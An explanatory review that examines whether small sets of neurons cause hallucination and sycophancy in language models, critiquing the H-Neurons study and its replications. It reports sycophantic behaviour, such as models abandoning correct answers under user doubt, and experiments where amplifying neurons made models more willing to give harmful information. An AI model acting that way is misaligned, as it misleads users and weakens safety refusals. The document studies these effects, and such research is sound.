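# Do Small Sets of Neurons Cause Broad Behaviours Such as Hallucination and Sycophancy in Language Models?

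## What does it mean to say that a few neurons cause a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers choose the architecture and training data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody designs the resulting computation. Interpretability researchers try to work out that computation. They have repeatedly found that a very small part of the network seems to account for a broad behaviour, such as inventing facts or agreeing with a mistaken user.

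The strongest claim is that fewer than one neuron in a thousand controls hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that "less than 0.1% of total neurons" were enough to predict whether a model's answer would be a hallucination. The paper then raised and lowered these neurons' activity and concluded that they "causally control over-compliance behavior", which it defines as satisfying a request at the cost of truth, safety or integrity. Its wording is weaker elsewhere, with "causally linked" in the abstract and "correlation" at the start of the discussion. These are different claims that need different kinds of experiment to support them.

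### The parts of the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the attention modules and feed-forward blocks have added up to layer ℓ)

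Here h_0 is the vector that represents the input token. The sum omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each component reads it. Because contributions add, an experimenter can remove or enlarge one on its own, but this alters the stream that later components read, which may change their contributions.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each position, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. If a user states an opinion in the first sentence of a prompt, attention heads bring that opinion to the position where the answer begins.

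The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In many recent models it has a gated form:

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down z

The vector x comes from the residual stream at one position. W_gate, W_up and W_down are learned matrices, σ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. A neuron is one entry of z, with one activation value per token. Neuron j computes two weighted sums of the entries of x, passes one through σ, and multiplies the results. If σ outputs 2 and the other sum is −0.5, the activation is −1. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, column j of W_down, to the block's output. A single neuron can therefore change the residual stream only along one line, in either direction, by an amount that varies from token to token. Large models have millions of neurons across their layers, so even 0.1% of them amounts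 to thousands of neurons.

A direction is a vector v in the space of activations. The projection of an activation onto v is its coordinate along that direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, use a common method to find a direction. They average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average over examples that do not, and rescale the difference to length 1. A direction can involve many neurons. Researchers turned to directions partly because many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

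### How researchers measure hallucination and sycophancy

Neither hallucination nor sycophancy has one agreed definition. This matters for claims about neurons, because researchers can only find neurons related to whatever they measured.

Hallucination first meant a machine translation unrelated to its source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning then shifted. In work on summarisation, even a true passage counted as hallucinated if the source document did not support it. Researchers later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source cannot confirm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use these terms slightly differently in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. An extrinsic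 hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. When they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". By this definition "I don't know" is not a hallucination, so a model's hallucination rate is not simply 100% minus its accuracy. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made many more errors, because it answered almost every question.

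To select their neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of a set of short trivia questions. They kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, leaving out refusals to answer. They therefore use "hallucination" to mean a stable factual error in a brief answer. Some researchers would not call this hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction between factuality, which requires a check against the world, and hallucination, which is a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. Under this distinction, a wrong trivia answer is a failure of factuality but not necessarily a hallucination.

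Sycophancy is looser still. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and measure it with four tests:

- Feedback: how much more often the assistant praises a text when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- "Are you sure?": how often the assistant apologises for a correct answer, or abandons it, after a challenge. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
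- Answers: how far accuracy moves when the user offers a tentative opinion. A wrong suggestion lowered it by up to 27% in Llama 2.
- Mimicry: how often the assistant repeats a user's misattribution of a poem that it can attribute correctly when asked.

Researchers have since applied the term "sycophancy" to different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered models openly giving in to users on checkable facts, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and one covered unspoken deference to the user's abilities. Of the 106 experts surveyed for the paper, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another.

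Even the most popular tests of sycophancy have problems. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that asking "Are you sure?" does not separate sycophancy from ordinary lack of robustness. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's disagreement can be real evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) partly addresses these problems by counting a case only when the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt, and by scoring agreement separately from praise. Gao and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with incorrect feedback, so their sycophancy result covers giving way under challenge but not flattery.

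### Five tools

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum turned into a probability, that researchers train on recorded activations to predict a label, such as whether an answer is hallucinated. If training penalises non-zero weights, most weights fall to zero, and those that remain pick out particular neurons. The model runs unchanged throughout. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe for refusal, for example, shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Earlier layers might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

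Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. The result can depend on which value is used. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 5 on almost every token and rises to 6 before a wrong answer. Setting it to zero removes 6 units, most of which had nothing to do with the error, while setting it to its average removes about 1. Damage from setting it to zero might therefore be weak evidence about the behaviour being studied.

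In activation scaling, the experimenter multiplies a neuron's activation by a constant while the model runs. Gao and colleagues used constants from 0 to 3, where 0 ablates the neuron, 1 changes nothing, and 3 triples the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. If a neuron's activation is zero on a token, scaling leaves it at zero. Large constants may give later layers vectors unlike those they receive in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason compliance in some models dipped at intermediate settings instead of rising steadily.

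Activation patching needs two runs, typically on prompts that differ in one respect. The experimenter copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how far the output follows. Barez and colleagues express the result as a fraction:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Suppose a model endorses a false claim with probability 0.2 on a neutral prompt and 0.8 when the user asserts the claim. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first raises the probability to 0.5, the recovered fraction is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. It can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not strictly a share of the effect. One advantage of copying over scaling is that the component produces each copied value on some prompt.

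Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, often at one layer and over many tokens. This addition does not depend on what the model was already computing, so it shifts the stream even on prompts that would never have shifted it that way. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore warn that a direction that changes a behaviour under steering may not be one the model uses to produce that behaviour without steering.

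### The claims that "cause" may stand for

Interpretability papers often don't say what they mean by causal words. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two human coders audited thirty papers and found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

Joshi and colleagues sort the possible claims with a ladder that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would changing A have changed B in this very case?). Evidence from one rung does not license a claim on the next. The ladder is useful but rather coarse for sets of neurons, because several quite different claims all rest on interventions. "This set of neurons causes this behaviour" could mean any of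 the following:

- The set predicts the behaviour. Its activations differ between cases that show the behaviour and cases that do not.
- Changing the set changes the behaviour. Some intervention on it makes the behaviour more or less frequent.
- The behaviour needs the set. Without the set's contribution, the behaviour disappears or becomes much weaker.
- The set suffices for the behaviour. The behaviour persists when only the set works normally and reference values replace everything else.
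- The set mediates the behaviour on ordinary inputs. When a change in the prompt brings the behaviour about, some or most of that effect passes through the set.
- The set affects little else. Interventions on it leave other behaviours roughly as they were.
- No other set would do as well.
- The finding holds across tasks and models.

Prediction is on the list because readers easily mistake it for a causal claim. Most of the others are matters of degree, and Barez and colleagues give formulas for three of them. If M is a score for the behaviour, necessity is 1 − M(set ablated) / M(intact model), and sufficiency is M(all but the set ablated) / M(intact model). Specificity is the set's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a list of control behaviours.

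Necessity and mediation are easy to confuse. A model may need a neuron that keeps its sentences grammatical in order to write flattery, but that neuron does not account for why one prompt draws flattery and another draws criticism.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers quiz questions about people. It gives a name if the total push towards answering exceeds 10, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". On questions about well-known people, it always gives the correct name. It has no information about obscure people, so any name it gives for them is a hallucination.

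In a hypothetical example, a model is asked 100 questions about obscure people. Sixty describe the person as "celebrated", and the other forty are plainly worded. The rest of the network, meaning everything except neuron N, contributes a push of 12 on the "celebrated" questions and 8.5 on the plain ones. These figures include neuron M, which behaves exactly like N. Neuron N adds 1 on every question about an obscure person and 0 on every question about a well-known one.

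| Condition | Total push, "celebrated" (60 questions) | Total push, plain wording (40 questions) | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 13 | 9.5 | 60 |
| N tripled | 15 | 11.5 | 100 |
| N set to zero | 12 | 8.5 | 60 |
| Only N active | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M tripled | 15 | 11.5 | 100 |

Among the answers the model gives, N is 1 for every wrong one and 0 for every right one, so it predicts hallucination perfectly. Tripling N also changes the behaviour, raising the count from 60 to 100. A paper could report both findings truthfully and describe N as a hallucination neuron that controls the model.

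Yet N is not necessary for the model to hallucinate. With N set to zero, the model gives the same 60 false answers, so the necessity score is 0. N is not sufficient either, because a push of 1 on its own never reaches the threshold. The word "celebrated" in the prompt moves the model from "I don't know" to an invented name, but N has the same value with or without that word, so N does not mediate the effect, which passes entirely through other components. N is also not unique, since M predicts the errors equally well and tripling M has the same result as tripling N.

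Suppose also that N is polysemantic and responds to digits in arithmetic problems, where tripling its activation causes wrong answers. Then N is not specific to hallucination. Suppose too that N's activation stays at zero while the model summarises documents. The model may still invent details in its summaries, but tripling N's activation has no effect on them because it remains zero.

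## What did the hallucination-neuron study do and find?

Gao and colleagues studied six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In each model, they trained a probe to tell wrong answers from right ones and selected the few neurons whose activity increased the probe's predicted chance of error, which they called H-Neurons. They then checked whether the same neurons already predicted errors before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Finally, they scaled the neurons' activations up and down and observed how the model's behaviour changed.

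### Choosing the questions

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, then kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They wanted errors that the model makes consistently, because a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right may be an accident of sampling.

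A drawback of this filter is that questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure things than questions it always gets right. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would separate the two groups well even if it had no part in producing the wrong answers, like neuron N in the invented example above. Questions with mixed results would have allowed a comparison between right and wrong answers to the same question, but the filter discards them. It also leaves out refusals, so both groups consist entirely of attempts to answer, which matters for the paper's interpretation of its neurons as promoting compliance.

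GPT-4o then marked the answer tokens in each response. In "The capital is Canberra", these would be the tokens in "Canberra". The other words would be much the same in a wrong answer, so including them would make correct and wrong responses harder to tell apart. According to the notes published with the code, a probe trained only on answer tokens predicted errors more accurately.

### The contribution score

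The probe needs one number per neuron. Raw activations are a poor choice, because a neuron can have a high activation and still add very little to the residual stream if its column of W_down is short. Gao and colleagues used a score called CETT instead:

CETT(j, t) = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h_t‖

Here z_j is the activation of neuron j at token t, w_j is the neuron's column of W_down, h_t is the output of the whole feed-forward block at that token, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron's activation is 2, its column has length 0.5, and the block's output has length 20, then the neuron's score is 2 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.05.

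The CETT score, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", comes from research on running models with less computation. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how many neurons a computer could skip without harming the output. They added together the contributions of all neurons that fell below a threshold, then divided the length of that sum by the length of the block's full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, dropping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered average benchmark performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to a single neuron.

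They describe the result as a measure of "causal efficacy", which seems too strong. CETT measures the size of a neuron's contribution relative to its own block's output. It doesn't measure whether later layers respond to that contribution, or whether the contribution makes a wrong answer more likely. It also isn't a true share of the output, because it can exceed 1. If two neurons contribute +10 and −9 along the same line and the others contribute nothing, the block's output has length 1 and the neurons score 10 and 9.

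The score also drops the sign of the activation. A neuron with an activation of −2 gets the same score as one with an activation of +2, although the two push the residual stream in opposite directions. This matters for the scaling experiments because tripling an activation triples the neuron's push on the residual stream, and the probe had no information about the sign of that push.

### Training the probe

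For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, so 2,000 responses gave 4,000 training examples. The positive class is the 1,000 examples from the answer tokens of hallucinated responses. The negative class is the other 3,000, which come from the answer tokens of correct responses and the non-answer tokens of all responses. The non-answer examples make the probe less likely to select neurons that are active throughout a response.

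The probe is a logistic regression, with this formula for the probability of hallucination:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

The vector x holds the neurons' scores and θ holds their weights. Training chooses the weights that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ|θ_j|

where y is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges for the absolute size of every weight, so a neuron keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to cover the charge. The H-Neurons are the neurons that end up with positive weights, meaning that a larger contribution raises the predicted probability of hallucination.

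In Gemma 3 4B, hallucination neurons make up 0.10 per thousand of all neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's size as 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in total, so the share comes to about 35 neurons, an average of about one per layer. That is a tenth of the upper limit implied by the headline figure of "less than 0.1%".

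Neurons outside the small set may also carry the information. For anyone who just wants a good detector, the code notes recommend an L2 penalty instead of L1. L2 shrinks weights without setting most of them to zero, and it typically improves accuracy by 1–3%. Gao and colleagues used L1 because they wanted a short list of neurons to study. The length of the list therefore depends partly on the method, and when several neurons have similar activity, which of them end up on an L1 list can be rather arbitrary.

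The paper is inconsistent about which class is positive. The text assigns the label 1 to hallucinated answers, but the printed formula assigns it to faithful ones, and another passage describes the aim as finding neurons "more active on faithful outputs". If the formula were correct, the H-Neurons would be associated with right answers, and the scaling results would need a different explanation. The formula is probably a mistake, because the code notes describe the paper's training mode as a contrast between hallucinated answer tokens and the three other groups, which matches the labels given in the text. Anyone repeating the study should still check which class is labelled 1 before scaling any neurons.

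A more substantial concern is how Gao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty, λ. They tried several values and chose the one that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They did this because a weak penalty lets the probe select neurons that the model needs for language in general, and suppressing those would damage the model.

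As a result, the set does not depend on prediction alone. The procedure already favours neurons that can be turned down without hurting trivia performance, so it would be unsurprising if suppressing H-Neurons left the model's trivia knowledge largely intact. The tuning is less of a problem for the paper's main behavioural result, because it adjusts only one number per model, and that number was not chosen to produce changes in compliance.

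### How well the neurons predict errors

The tests were harder than the training. The model answered each question only once, so the test data included the unstable errors that had been excluded from training, and the probe received only the answer tokens. The tests used new TriviaQA questions, search-engine queries from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that do not exist. For comparison, Gao and colleagues also tested a probe that used randomly chosen neurons instead of H-Neurons.

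Probes using the H-Neurons were generally more accurate than those using random neurons. Cavus and colleagues report that the gap in the original study was about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ, and 11 on NQ-Open. The result on BioASQ's biomedical questions is fairly impressive for a probe trained on trivia, because it makes it less likely that the neurons merely track some quirk of the TriviaQA questions.

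The clearest failure was Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where its H-Neurons reached 43.1% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for random neurons and about 50% for chance. This casts some doubt on the idea that H-Neurons register fabrication in general, because a detailed answer about something that does not exist is a clear case of fabrication. However, this was only one of six models, and the result may be specific to that model's probe.

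The random comparison is also easy to beat, because 35 neurons drawn at random from 348,160 may well include almost none that are informative. Beating it shows that the selection found a real signal, but not whether many other sets of 35 would have predicted errors just as well.

### Are the neurons there before instruction tuning?

Gao and colleagues next applied the probes they had trained on the instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, without retraining the probes. Base models continue text and do not naturally answer questions, so the researchers added "Answer:" to each prompt and stopped the output at the first line break.

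Instruction tuning can shift the overall size of activations, which makes the probe's original cut-off unreliable. The researchers therefore measured AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring would give 0.5. All six base models scored well above 0.5 on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and the Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA.

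The researchers also measured how much instruction tuning changed the angle of each neuron's W_up and W_down weights. They standardised the two changes, averaged them, and ranked all the neurons in the model from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so a typical neuron would rank about 0.5. In Mistral-Small, the H-Neurons averaged about 0.97, which puts them among the neurons that tuning changed least. The Gemma and Llama averages were above 0.58, a much weaker but still statistically clear tendency.

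Gao and colleagues conclude from this that H-Neurons arise in pre-training, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, and that instruction tuning mostly preserves them. The evidence supports this claim about the predictive signal, but it is weaker evidence about the origin of hallucination itself. If the neurons mainly respond to unfamiliar subjects, we would expect that response in a base model too. A neuron's role can also change while its weights stay the same, because tuning changes the components that feed into it and read from it. The paper's scaling experiments might have helped clarify the origin of hallucination, but they used the instruction-tuned models.

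### Scaling the neurons

To test whether H-Neurons play a causal role, Gao and colleagues scaled the activations of all of them by factors from 0 to 3. They hypothesised that a model hallucinates because it is over-compliant, meaning that it supplies an answer because the user wants one, when it should admit that it doesn't know. If H-Neurons drive this tendency, amplifying them should also make the model give in to users in situations unrelated to trivia, so the researchers tested four such situations.

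| Test | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | The question contains a false premise | The model answers without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A supplied passage contradicts a well-known fact | The model gives the answer that the passage supports |
| "Are you sure?" | The user doubts a correct answer | The model's final answer is wrong |
| Harmful requests | The user asks for something dangerous | The model provides harmful information |

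The paper includes a short derivation to justify scaling as a method. Multiplying neuron j's activation by α changes the block's output from h to h + (α − 1)h_j, where h_j is that neuron's contribution. The new CETT is therefore

α‖h_j‖ / ‖h + (α − 1)h_j‖

One neuron contributes so little that scaling it by α hardly changes the denominator, and its score becomes roughly α times what it was. With a starting CETT of 0.01 and a factor of 3, the new value lies between 0.0294 and 0.0306, so the factor controls a single neuron's contribution fairly accurately. We cannot infer from this how behaviour will respond, and the experiments scaled the whole set of neurons at once.

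Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. It rose more steeply in the smaller models, where the average slope was about 3.03, than in the larger ones, where it was 2.40. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, moving from 0 to 3 adds about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. That would be a real effect, but far too small to turn a behaviour fully on or off. A single slope also doesn't show the dips in compliance at intermediate factors in some models.

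### Is "over-compliance" the right reading?

There is a good case for the hypothesis, because its prediction about tasks quite different from the probe's training data was broadly correct. The probe learned only from trivia answers, all of which were attempts to comply, so the neurons were not selected for their effect on how a model handles a sceptical user or a dangerous request.

General damage to the model is not a very good alternative explanation either. It could explain some of the results at high factors, because a confused model may fail to notice a false premise or may change a correct answer at random, and both would count as compliance in the first and third tests. But a confused model should not become better at finding the answer that a passage supports, or at giving usable harmful information. Damage should also grow as the factor moves away from 1 in either direction, whereas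 compliance was generally lower below 1 and higher above it.

The main weakness is that Gao and colleagues describe no control for the scaling experiments, although they did compare H-Neurons with random neurons for detection. It is therefore hard to know how much of the effect is specific to these neurons. Perhaps tripling the activations of any 35 neurons with similarly large contributions would make the model more compliant.

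An L1 penalty discourages large weights, and a neuron whose score varies widely can influence the prediction with a small weight. So the probe will tend to favour such neurons unless the scores are first put on a common scale, a step the paper does not mention. A fair control would therefore need neurons from the same layers with contributions of about the same size. Neurons drawn entirely at random would often contribute so little that tripling their contributions would do almost nothing.

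*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem, because its creators score it the other way round. They built the benchmark to test whether models stick to the documents they are given. In the part that Gao and colleagues used, each school-level science question comes with an invented passage supporting a false answer, and that answer counts as correct. The standard prompt tells the model to respond "using only the information provided in the context". GPT-4o's accuracy was 96.3% when it answered from memory and 47.5% with the misleading passages, and Ming and colleagues treat the second figure as a failure of faithfulness.

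By their scoring, amplifying H-Neurons improves the model. In Gao and colleagues' own description, the model receives fabricated information and has to answer questions based on it. Following the passage is compliance, but it is debatable whether it is too much compliance. A model that ignored supplied documents whenever they conflicted with its memory would be a poor tool for answering questions about a company's latest policies, for example.

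The results would also fit the explanation that H-Neurons respond to the model's own uncertainty. Such neurons would be more active on questions that the model always gets wrong, so the probe would find them. Amplifying them might make the model rely less on its own knowledge and more on whatever is in the prompt, including a false premise, a misleading passage or a user's doubts. This would explain the first three tests about as well as over-compliance does. Over-compliance better explains the results on harmful requests, since refusing those has little to do with factual knowledge. Researchers might distinguish the two explanations by testing whether amplification makes a model less likely to say "I don't know" when the prompt contains no premise, passage or doubts to rely on. It should if the neurons cause over-compliance, but if they signal uncertainty, amplification might well have the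 opposite effect.

That test would also address a gap in the study. None of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, which is the behaviour the neurons were selected to predict. Inferring that the neurons cause hallucination because they affect compliance depends on the hypothesis that hallucination is a form of over-compliance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) measured factual errors while scaling H-Neurons and found no significant change.

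Gao and colleagues suggest that H-Neurons could help to detect hallucinations, perhaps token by token in longer responses. They are cautious about using the neurons to prevent hallucinations, writing that "simple suppression or amplification of neuron activations proves insufficient for effective control". They say it is difficult to reduce hallucination without also making the model less helpful.

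## Do the hallucination-neuron results hold up when others repeat them?

Researchers who repeated the work again found small sets of neurons that predict wrong answers, but the selected neurons change when the data change, and silencing them has not reliably made models more accurate. Only one of the researchers retested over-compliance, the behaviour that Gao and colleagues claimed the neurons control, and found an effect in one small model.

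### Predicting wrong answers

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection procedure on Gemma 3 4B, one of the six original models, and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They trained a separate probe for each of three question sets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, and BioASQ, which covers biomedical questions. They filtered the questions for consistent answers, as in the original study.

Their main measure is AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. Suppose a probe scores three hallucinated answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct answers at 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value well below 0.5, the level of chance, means that the probe tends to rank correct answers above hallucinated ones, so its scores carry information but would mislead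 anyone who took a high score as a sign of hallucination.

The results below are for Gemma 3 4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers.

| Question set | Neurons selected | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 91.6% | 71.0% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 62.9% | 70.7% |

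MedGemma's AUROCs were a little lower, at 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612. Detection therefore replicates, though weakly on NQ-Open.

Cavus and colleagues also say that they exceeded the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare two different measures, the amount by which their AUROC exceeds 0.5 and the amount by which H-Neurons beat random neurons in accuracy. The last two columns of the table are more comparable, because the original tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In those columns, the repeat did somewhat worse on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. It did much better on BioASQ, partly because its probe was trained on BioASQ, whereas the original probe was trained only on trivia. With a probe trained only on trivia, balanced accuracy on BioASQ was 78.1%, which is still better than the original.

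Gao and colleagues discarded refusals, but Cavus and colleagues marked them as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined would count as hallucinated. This may have made detection easier, because the probe could succeed partly by telling refusals apart from answers.

The closest match to the original detector is on a personal project website. Hugo Nguyen's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* (2026) reports a probe with 38 positive-weight neurons that is 76.5% accurate on questions outside the training set, almost identical to the original 76.9%. Nguyen's progress report, *Week 2*, adds that 36 of the 38 neurons track a response's length more strongly than its truth when scored over the whole response. The original probe reads only the answer tokens, so length may affect it less.

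Researchers can also predict errors before the model starts its answer. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) recorded neurons at the last token of the prompt in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its probes did about as well as probes that used the same number of values from the residual stream. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) obtained AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 on medical questions at about the same point. The neurons can't be responding to a false answer, because the model hasn't written one yet. The signal might reflect a guess that is already forming, or just the model's unfamiliarity with the subject, which is one of the alternative explanations for H-Neurons.

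### Does the method find the same neurons each time?

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks as a minimum standard for any claim that links a behaviour to a few particular neurons, and they applied all five to Gemma 3 4B. For every check except the intervention, they used the TriviaQA neurons from a second run. That run selected ten neurons instead of nine, which made the total for those checks 22 across the three question sets.

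Cavus and colleagues first checked whether each selected neuron had a close substitute. Nineteen of the 22 had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one unselected neuron. The paper does not report how many ordinary neurons have equally close substitutes, so we can't tell whether H-Neurons are unusual in this respect. Either way, other neurons could have been selected in their place.

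For the second check, they retrained the probe five times on resampled data and compared the resulting sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open, all below their suggested minimum of 0.7. At 0.47, two sets of ten neurons share about six. Vaddi and Vaddi got a similar average, 0.467, when they changed only the random seed.

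Third, Cavus and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with L2, which spreads weight across similar neurons, and took the same number of top-ranked neurons. These included only one of the ten original neurons for TriviaQA, two of the eight for BioASQ and none of the four for NQ-Open. The fourth check is an intervention, discussed below.

The fifth check compared the neurons found with different question sets. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none, so no neuron was found with all three. Cavus and colleagues infer that the neurons are partly specific to each dataset.

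I think this is the least informative check. Their significance test is very easy to pass because it compares the overlap with random draws from 348,160 neurons, where even one shared neuron would be unlikely. The second check gives a better comparison. The Jaccard index was 0.29 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, compared with 0.47 for TriviaQA and resampled versions of itself. Much of the disagreement between datasets may therefore arise because the method is unstable. One set also has only four neurons, which limits how much it can overlap with another.

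The size of the set also depends on the settings. When Nguyen weakened the penalty, the number of positive-weight neurons rose from 38 to 219 and accuracy rose by four points to 80.5%. The neuron with the largest weight in the smaller set ranked fifth in the larger one. On its own, that neuron had an AUROC of 0.590, while another reached 0.703.

These results are consistent with the claim that the selected neurons predict hallucinations, but they count against Gao and colleagues' stronger claim that their tuning procedure makes the subset "comprehensive enough to fully capture the signals driving hallucinations". The subset leaves out neurons that carry much the same information, and some that would improve the prediction.

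### Is hallucination one mechanism across domains?

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether a probe trained in one domain can detect errors in another. They trained probes for six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every probe on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on other domains. The drop appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. They conclude that hallucination involves different sets of neurons in different domains.

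The tasks they chose make this conclusion hard to accept as it stands:

| Domain | Task | AUROC of the domain's own probe | AUROC of the trivia probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Answer a trivia question in free text | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Legal | Choose a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Financial | Label a sentence's sentiment in one of three ways | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Answer a school science question with four options | 0.802 | 0.604 |
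| Moral | Make a two-way moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Decide whether code has a vulnerability | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Only the trivia task requires the model to produce a fact. Few people would call it a hallucination when a model labels a positive sentence "neutral", and missing a vulnerability in code isn't one either. The experiment does show that a trivia probe is a poor general detector of mistakes, but it provides much less evidence about whether a probe trained on invented facts in one field would detect them in another.

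Some probes scored below chance when tested on a different domain. On moral judgements, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 in Nemotron-4B, and a legal probe scored 0.256 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons that predict hallucination in one domain predict correct answers in another. A bias towards one answer could also produce scores below chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another. Most of its errors on the first task are "yes" answers, so a probe can find errors by detecting "yes". On the second task most "yes" answers are correct, so the same probe rates correct answers as more likely to be errors than wrong ones.

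Small test sets, of 26 to 264 examples, also make the individual results less reliable. The smallest was for moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence interval for the moral probe runs from 0.544 to 0.935. On those 26 examples, the trivia probe scored higher than the moral probe (0.876 against 0.805). Llama's financial probe has an AUROC of 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in the paper's robustness check, a difference as large as the overall drop the paper reports. That overall drop is probably real, because the within-domain average is much more stable, at 0.78 in the main results and 0.79 in the robustness check.

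Vaddi and Vaddi also use a different formula for CETT. They do not divide by the size of the block's output, and they keep the activation's sign. This probably matters less than the choice of tasks. Vankadaru and colleagues compared the normalised score with a simpler activation measure, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.003 in almost every comparison. They did not test whether the choice of score affects transfer.

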